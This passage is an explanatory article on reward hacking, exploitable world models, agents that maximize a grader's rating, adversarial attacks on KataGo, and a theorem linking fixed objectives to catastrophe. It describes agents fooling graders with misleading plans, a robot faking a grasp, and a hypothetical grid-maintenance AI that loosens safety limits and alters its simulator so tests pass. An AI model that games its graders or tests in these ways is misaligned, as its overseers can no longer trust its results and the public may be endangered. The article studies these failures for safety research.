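The definition follows one for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In that paper the world is fixed, and two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is unavoidable on large policy sets, except in the same special cases. The theorem on world models implies their result.

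They also had a more positive result for finite sets of policies. For any reward function, there is another that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair or rating them all the same. It may tie two policies that the original reward function separates, but it never prefers the worse one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from the original statement.

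World models have no such general guarantee. The paper's counterexample has three policies and two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the policy that always takes the rewarded action has value 10 in every world model, and the policy that never takes it has value 0. The third policy takes it in only one state and has a value between 0.5 and 9.5. Every world model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, without ties.

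That example contains no exploitation, and any model would be safe to use in it. It disproves only the claim that an imperfect but harmless model always exists. But small sets of policies can also be dangerous, because a model can reverse the ranking of just two.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies has opposite rankings and both gaps in value exceed ε. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each state and action, take half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for the next state, and let δ be the largest of these numbers. For any ε > 0 and any two distinct models, define

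H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The theorem states that the two models are not ε-exploitable on any policy set whenever 1/(1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ), and that H(ε, δ) is the largest limit that guarantees this.

The proof starts from an earlier result on how far the two models can disagree about the value of a single policy. With h = 1/(1 − γ), the difference is at most

B = h − h / [1 + (h − 1)δ]

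A reversal with both gaps above ε requires errors in the two policies' values that add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. If B is at most ε, such a reversal cannot happen. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula for H.

If δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, then H = ½ [2 + √400] = 11, so γ can be as high as 10/11, or about 0.91.

A world with two states reaches this limit. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives none and has no exit. In reality, action A always keeps the agent in the rewarding state, while action B has a 1% chance of moving it to the other one. The model swaps the effects of the two actions, so a planner that uses it chooses B, although no predicted probability is off by more than one percentage point. With an effective horizon of 11, the true value of always choosing A is 11 and that of always choosing B is 10. With an effective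 horizon of 100, the true values are 100 and about 50, so the planner loses about half the available reward.

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so planning ten times further ahead requires δ to be about a hundred times smaller. This is hard to achieve because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, not an average. The maze model that is wrong about a single wall has δ = 1, because it assigns probability 1 to an impossible move. Its safe horizon is 1 + ε, or 2 steps for ε = 1, even if all its other predictions are correct.

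### An example with three states

The paper illustrates these results with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Only s₀ gives a reward, which is 1 per step. The agent is equally likely to start in any state, and γ is 0.9. One transition model, which can represent the real world, stays fixed throughout. Under this model, a₀ leads to s₀ with probability 0.7, 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the current state, while a₁ leads to s₀ with probability 0.1 from every state. The policies differ only in θ, the probability of choosing a₀, which is the same in all three states.

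An agent that always chooses a₁ has a one-third chance of a reward at the start and a 0.1 chance at each later step. Its value is 1/3 + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1/3 + 0.9, or about 1.23. For an agent that always chooses a₀, the value of each state equals its reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state. Solving these equations for the three states gives 6.56, 5.33 and 5.21, which average 5.70. The real value rises steadily with θ from 1.23 to 5.70.

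The paper compares this world with four models. The table gives the largest reversal among the policies described by θ and the largest the theorem allows.

| Learned model | δ | Largest reversal | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions have the same effect | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Real probabilities blended with 30% uniform chance | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Predicted value falls until θ ≈ 0.3, then rises | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
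| Predicted value falls throughout | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

In the model whose predicted value falls and then rises, a gradual climb ends at the best real policy if it starts above a θ of about 0.3, and at the worst if it starts below. In the model whose predicted value falls throughout, every climb ends at always choosing a₁, which has a real value of 1.23 instead of 5.70. This second model has the smaller δ, so although δ bounds the possible loss, a smaller δ doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

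The blended model gets the values wrong, at 1.86 and 4.85 instead of 1.23 and 5.70, but it keeps their order, only because θ is the same in every state. Once policies can vary by state, the model reverses at least one pair, as the main theorem implies it must. For example, a policy that chooses a₀ 90% of the time in s₀ and never elsewhere has a real value of 2.40, and one that chooses a₀ only in s₂ has a real value of 2.51, but their values in the blended model are 2.82 and 2.69. Choosing a₀ everywhere is the best policy both in the blended model and in reality, so a search that finds the model's optimum still finds the best real policy despite this reversal.

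### Short plans and constant replanning

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for exploitation of the learned model in a working planner. At each step, a policy network proposes five sequences of actions. The planner improves each one by following the gradient of predicted reward with respect to the actions, much as an image attack follows the gradient with respect to the pixels. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

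Spieler and Behnke tested this on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum that moves chaotically. The agent planned 15 steps ahead. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. They suggest this is likely because the horizon was short enough and because constant replanning may compensate for errors in the model.

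This version of the planner had no penalty for uncertain predictions, so pessimistic scoring can't explain the result. The evidence is limited to one task, on which agents of this kind averaged a return of only 147 out of a possible 1,000. The check therefore mostly shows that the model's predicted returns were not much higher than the actual returns of a mediocre policy.

On other tasks, planning further ahead or taking more gradient steps sometimes made performance worse. Spieler and Behnke think an inaccurate model may be the cause, especially when plans run longer than the sequences used in training. This fits the idea of a safe horizon, but a short plan can still have a long effective horizon, because the planner adds a learned estimate of all the reward that comes after the plan ends. A search can exploit errors in that estimate too.

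Replanning helps most when small errors add up, because each new plan starts from the real state. It helps less with an error that stays in the model. For example, an agent facing the misjudged wall would bump into it, replan and choose the same route.

### Fresh data from the real world

Updating the model can remove that error. The Acrobot agent played another real episode after every 100 training updates and added it to its data. When the agent carries out a plan that relies on a false prediction, the model gets an example to learn from, as in active learning. This may be another reason for the small gaps.

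*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a longer version of their paper, describes such a cycle. The agent acts in the real environment, the model trains on the results, the policy trains in the improved model, and the cycle repeats. One round was enough for Doom, because random play already showed most of what the agent needed. In a harder task, an agent may have to become fairly skilled before it can reach most situations.

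Reward models also improve with new data as the policy changes, but people or another model must judge the new answers. With a world model, the environment supplies the correct next state after every action. But the agent has to make the mistake at least once to get this correction, which may be unacceptable for a car or a surgical robot.

Acting on the best plan also corrects the model only where it is too optimistic. If the model predicts a wall where there is a door, no plan will go that way, so the agent won't collect the data that would correct the error. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore suggest rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

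### Repairing a model with comparisons

When real trials are too dangerous or expensive, people may still be able to spot impossible predictions. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing someone two imagined sequences of events and asking which is more realistic. The method uses the Bradley–Terry model, as reward models do, but the score of a sequence σ is its log-probability under the world model:

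ℓ(σ) = Σ log T̂(next state | state, action)

Training on the answers makes realistic sequences more probable and unrealistic ones less so, provided the question is about realism. If one imagined agent reaches its goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall and another takes 7 steps to go around it, someone judging success may prefer the first, and training on that answer would reinforce the model's error.

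A comparison contains much less information than an observed transition. On small puzzle games, a model trained from scratch on comparisons needed about a million of them to match or beat one trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and concentrates the comparisons where several copies of it disagree.

In one experiment, researchers trained maze models on 500 transitions per copy, then gave each method 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of moves the model predicted correctly.

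| Maze | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW's advantage over evenly spread questions shrinks in the larger mazes, where it is within the margin of error. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread comparisons raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that evenly spread questions overwrite predictions that were already correct.

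In these tests, a program that knew the true rules, rather than a person, answered every question without error. Human judges would make mistakes, particularly about subtle physics. The experiments measured how accurate the repaired models were and how much their copies disagreed, but not how well agents performed after planning in them. After repair, the model of the largest maze still predicted about 5% of moves incorrectly, and a planner could choose a route that depends on one of those errors.

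## Agents built to maximize a grader's evaluation

An agent that plans in a learned world model can go wrong even when its reward is correct. One design for advanced AI also uses a learned model for the reward. Developers would train a function to predict how highly people would rate a plan's results, and the AI would search for the plan with the highest predicted rating. Researchers call such a function, or a person who does the same job, a grader.

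The dispute over this design concerns systems much more capable than those in the earlier experiments, so it relies largely on arguments and analogies. However, a recent theorem formalizes part of the case against the design.

### Learned concepts and highest scores

Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk point out that neural networks can learn concepts well even when nobody can define them. Image generators produce faces that people take for photographs, though no programmer could write down everything that makes a picture look like a human face. The sceptics argue that if networks can learn faces this well from examples, they can probably learn human values well enough too.

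The usual reply is that networks can learn the concept, but that this may not make planning safe. A face generator turns random numbers into pictures like those in its training data, rather than searching for the picture that scores highest as a face. Setting all the random inputs of StyleGAN2, one such generator, to zero gives an ordinary face, because zero is the most typical input. A planner that maximizes a learned value function does something more like adjusting an image's pixels until a classifier's "face" score stops rising. One gradient step was often enough to turn random noise into an input that an image classifier gave a chosen label. The success of face generators is therefore weak evidence that a network's highest-rated picture would be a face, or that its highest-rated plan would be good.

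Sceptics also argue that training a network on an objective rarely produces a system that pursues that objective to extremes. Language models trained to predict text do not steer conversations towards predictable text, and people, whose brains learn to predict what they will see, do not sit in dark rooms to make those predictions perfect. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary training creates a relentless maximizer by accident, but it does not apply to a system deliberately designed to search for the highest rating. The examples also come mostly from learning to predict, where training does not reward changing the world to make prediction easier. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions do affect its score.

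Sceptics in this debate also cite the experts who wrongly expected very large networks to overfit and fail on new cases, as evidence that experienced pessimists can dismiss methods that work. They do not claim that a learned function is safe to maximize because overfitting is often benign. That would not follow, since the linear model predicted well but failed under search.

### Sampling plans instead of maximizing

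Some sceptics answer that a planner does not have to maximize anything. Developers can combine an image generator with a classifier and sample pictures that are both realistic and likely to show what they want. A planner could similarly combine a model of ordinary plans, p, with a learned judge that accepts or rejects each one, and sample from

q(plan) = p(plan) × P(accepted | plan) / P(accepted)

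The density ratio q/p is then at most 1/P(accepted). If the judge accepts one ordinary plan in 1,000, no plan becomes more than 1,000 times as likely, the same limit as for best-of-1,000.

Whether this is safe depends on how ambitious the goal is. Suppose that, among ordinary plans, the judge accepts every good one and one in 100,000 bad ones. If the goal is modest enough that one plan in 1,000 is good, only about 1% of the accepted plans are bad. If it is so ambitious that only one in a million is good, about 91% of the accepted plans are bad, even though the judge is just as accurate.

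Critics of the face analogy argue that guiding a generator towards faces works because faces are common in its training data. They predict that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce distorted faces, however good the classifier guiding it. Similarly, a plan to cure a disease that nobody can yet treat may be very unlike the plans a model was trained on. Sceptics of this argument reply that the model would keep learning from its own results, so it would produce unusual but good plans more often. The judge would then have to improve as well, because it would be evaluating plans unlike those it learned from.

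### Wanting a result and wanting a good evaluation

Other researchers agree that a strong search will find a grader's mistakes, but they blame the decision to make the grader's output the agent's goal. They call this grader optimization and argue that an agent can value something without pursuing a grader's output. Here, "value" means only that the agent's choices depend on its predictions about that thing.

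In one illustration, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, he would behave the same way in both cases. But suppose she is attracted to the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve him. A son who cares about her ratings will start spending time near the gym teacher. If he becomes far more intelligent than she is, he may discover meaningless scribbles and gestures that would make her give an absurdly high rating. A son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a trick.

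For example, an agent whose task is to produce diamonds might have two plans. Plan A would produce 10 diamonds, and the grader would estimate 10. Plan B would produce none, but its description is so misleading that the grader would estimate a million. An agent that knows all this will choose B if its goal is a high estimate and A if its goal is diamonds.

But if the agent is fooled as well and expects a million diamonds from B, it will choose B under either goal. The two designs behave differently only when the agent can recognize the mistake. More capable agents can recognize more mistakes, so the difference between the designs should grow with ability. Only the agent that values diamonds has a reason to correct for the optimizer's curse by distrusting estimates that look too good, because the other agent values the estimate itself.

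None of this requires the agent to tamper with a physical grader. The grader could be a formula inside the agent or a prediction of what an absent expert would say about the plan.

The same critics object to searching through every possible plan, whatever the goal. Someone choosing among three research projects may misjudge one because of a bad mood, but the mistake will probably be modest. A search over all long sequences of actions will include those that cause the largest errors in the evaluation. A sensible agent would also decide which plans are worth considering and avoid those likely to distort its judgement.

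The criticism does not apply to a grader that gives 1 to a single plan, written out in full, and 0 to every other plan, because such a grader cannot be exploited. But its designers must already know the plan they want, and the purpose of an advanced system is to find plans that people could not find themselves.

One proposed fix is to make the grader more capable as the agent improves, since checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. But checking may no longer be easier if the agent knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it.

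### Whether direct values avoid the problem

The most serious objection is that developers may also fail to give an agent the value they intended. Suppose they reward an agent whenever it reaches a diamond, and it comes to value the sight of diamonds. A capable agent might then arrange to see diamonds everywhere without producing any. This failure resembles fooling a grader, except that the mistake is in the agent's values rather than in the grader's evaluation.

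Defenders of direct values reply that an agent with such values has no particular wish to increase the gap between its values and human ones. The same is true of an agent that maximizes a grader's rating, which takes whichever rating is higher, honest or dishonest. In both designs, the harm comes from a strong search for something that differs from what people want.

Defenders of direct values also argue that their design has fewer ways to fail. A grader-optimizing design needs both an agent that pursues the grader's rating and a grader that the agent cannot fool, while a design with direct values needs only an agent that pursues diamonds. Critics answer that developers can instil the right value only by rewarding the right behaviour, which requires evaluating behaviour accurately. If developers could do that, they would already have a good grader.

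This answer is persuasive only if both designs need equally good evaluation, and they may not. During training, an evaluator has to be right about the behaviour that actually occurs, and occasional mistakes may do little harm. A grader that an agent searches against has to be right about every plan the agent can find. An evaluator could therefore be good enough to teach a value but unsafe to maximize. Nobody can yet say which mistakes in training would change an agent's values, so it is unknown how much lower the standard for teaching is.

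Graders have a clear advantage in letting people change their minds. Someone who is unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give high ratings to plans that help settle the question, while an agent with a fixed desire for diamonds may resist a later correction. But the grader must rate the plans that help settle the question above every plan that would fool it, or an agent built to maximize its ratings will choose one that fools it.

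An agent with direct values can also make mistakes. The son who cares about working hard might read about brain surgery, overestimate its benefits and ask a friend to operate on him. Defenders of direct values claim only that he does not look for such mistakes on purpose and would want to avoid them if he knew about them.

### What training against a grader produces

Reinforcement learning already uses graders, so it matters whether this training produces agents that pursue high ratings. A policy can get high rewards without representing the grader. When researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, the policy presumably learned to do backflips, not to choose actions by predicting what the judges would think.

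However, training is itself a search, and it can exploit a grader even if the agent has no such goal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions a robot that learned to look as if it were grasping an object without grasping it. Gao and colleagues' language models also exploited their reward models, though probably without any such goal. Designing an agent to value a result rather than its evaluation therefore doesn't protect against mistakes that training finds and rewards.

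An agent that plans to maximize a grader's rating can exploit the grader sooner than a policy trained on those ratings. Training strengthens only behaviour that the policy has already tried, so developers have some chance to notice a trick as it becomes more common. The planner can work out a new trick and use it the first time it acts.

Training might also turn an agent that pursues the intended result into one that pursues high ratings. If a grader repeatedly makes the same mistake, predicting its ratings will earn a higher score than pursuing the intended result. Once a policy starts to make such predictions, further training will favour them. Arguments alone cannot establish how often this happens.

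### Whether anything plays the attacker

In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of attacks may soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the 1% that still work. Some sceptics think this is the wrong comparison for AI training, because if a method gives an AI system good values 99% of the time, nobody is searching for the other 1%. Users do try to make chatbots break their rules, but the chatbots do not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make them do so.

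Those who think safety must withstand adversarial search reply that an agent's own planner can act as the attacker. For example, an agent may use tree search, which explores many sequences of actions and rates the results with a learned value network. Even without hostile intent, this search can find inputs that the network overrates.

Sceptics answer that the planner is part of the agent, and the agent can control how it uses the planner. Similarly, a person can decline to read a book written to be as convincing as possible, whether or not it is true. This answer requires an agent that knows roughly when its judgement is unreliable and limits its planning accordingly, which a simple tree search does not do.

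KataGo, a Go program that combines tree search with a learned evaluation of positions, plays better than any human, so strong search against a learned evaluation does not always fail. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an opponent that was trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computation and beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. A later opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

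KataGo's ordinary play benefits from exactly known rules and from finished games that show who won, so training can correct many of the evaluation's mistakes. A planner in the real world would lack both. Even with these advantages, training left mistakes that a targeted search could find.

### Which helper models a system could exploit

Many plans for making AI safe use helper models to train or check a main system. For each plan, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helpers. These ratings are subjective.

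| Method | How it works | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | The system learns to raise a reward model's score | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI models help people judge work that is hard to check | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The system learns to copy human actions | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
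| Imitative amplification | A model that imitates people consults copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Developers test the system or inspect its internal workings | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system has a strong incentive to exploit its helper when the helper's output is the training signal, because any exploit then earns a reward. The incentive is weak in imitation learning, where the system gains nothing by going beyond the human examples, but imitation also limits the system to roughly human ability. In imitative amplification, the model has good information about its own weaknesses and so could exploit its copies, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail.

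Developers who adjust the training and try again after every failed audit gradually select for systems that pass, even though the audit gives no direct reward for passing. Researchers can overfit a test set in a similar way by using it repeatedly.

Based on these ratings, FAR.AI proposes that developers keep a system away from helpers it does not need for training, and use several different checks so that one trick is unlikely to defeat them all. It also suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier state and retraining it with an updated helper. The helper then only has to resist repeated use of the same trick. Wolf and colleagues later got their best results from a similar procedure, although some overoptimization remained.

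FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they will solve it only afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so smaller failures would be acceptable. For example, stickers on road signs might trick a self-driving car into circling the block. If the car's reward model still penalizes crashes correctly, this is a nuisance but hurts nobody.

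### A theorem about fixed objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, maximizing a fixed objective leads to catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

Let r*(o) be the true value of an outcome o, between −1 and 1, and let r̂(o) be the proxy reward. Developers fix the proxy first. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

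Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. V₀ is the highest average true value of any policy chosen without information about the world or about what people want. V̄ is the highest average true value that results from maximizing a reward function chosen without that information, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value in that case. They assume V̄ is at least 0. They call a result catastrophic if its average true value falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

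Random behaviour counts as safe partly by definition, because the threshold cannot be higher than V₀. The important assumption is that V₀ is far above V̄. Marklund and colleagues defend it by arguing that large-scale harm requires competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

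Another example is an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid and whose objective rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to get any change accepted. If it is highly capable, it may loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, which makes a serious blackout more likely.

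The main theorem concerns the mutual information I(r*; r̂), the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true values. If the agent's average true value is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × D(V†‖V̄ + σ̄/2)

where

D(u‖v) = u log₂(u/v) + (1 − u) log₂[(1 − u)/(1 − v)]

Here a measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, we find the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about in each possible world, then average over the worlds. The largest of these averages is a.

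A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome has value 1 (safe) with probability s and value 0 otherwise, and the outcomes are randomly divided into 1/a groups, only one of which will be attainable. Developers do not know which group this will be when they fix the proxy, so the outcome it ranks highest in a typical group has to be safe. Raising the probability that this outcome is safe from s to V† takes at least D(V†‖s) bits per group. The groups are independent, so the total is at least D(V†‖s)/a bits.

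With s = 0.001, V† = 0.5 and a = one in a million, each group needs about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Getting all this information from people's choices between randomly selected pairs of outcomes, at one bit per choice, would take at least 4 million choices, which is expensive but not impossible.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. For D to reach a terabyte with V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That could be right if nearly all possible outcomes are meaningless noise,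 but the estimate depends entirely on that assumption.

### Which conditions are doubtful

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This excludes generalization, the ability sceptics emphasize when they compare human values with faces. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The bound is the same, except that a is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

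They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, a stays the same. But suppose a group contains 10 million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Then the chance that at least one is attainable is more than 99.99%, so a is close to 1 and the factor of a million disappears. Real outcomes probably fall between these extremes, and the size of the bound depends heavily on where they fall.

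The theorem also requires the true values to be independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about. This is questionable, since people's values developed in response to things that can happen to them.

Another condition is that the agent knows its environment exactly and finds the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues show that a weaker agent can do better. They start from the best policies that someone could choose without information, and limit how far the agent can move from them in KL divergence. If some of these policies can turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some limit give an average true value above V₀. They call this Goldilocks' law. It resembles the rise and fall of gold reward in language models, but it guarantees only that a suitable limit exists. It doesn't provide a way to find the limit or predict how large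 the benefit would be.

Developers can also change an objective after they see what an agent does. The theorem covers only objectives that stay fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuously learning people's preferences as one way to reduce the risk. They note that developers can usually correct any particular failure once they find it, but that there may be too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

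The paper's abstract applies its results to any objective from today's industrial AI development. But its conclusion notes that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then freeze the weights, so the deployed system does not explicitly maximize its training objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system might still behave as if it were maximizing some objective, and under what conditions it would be safe.
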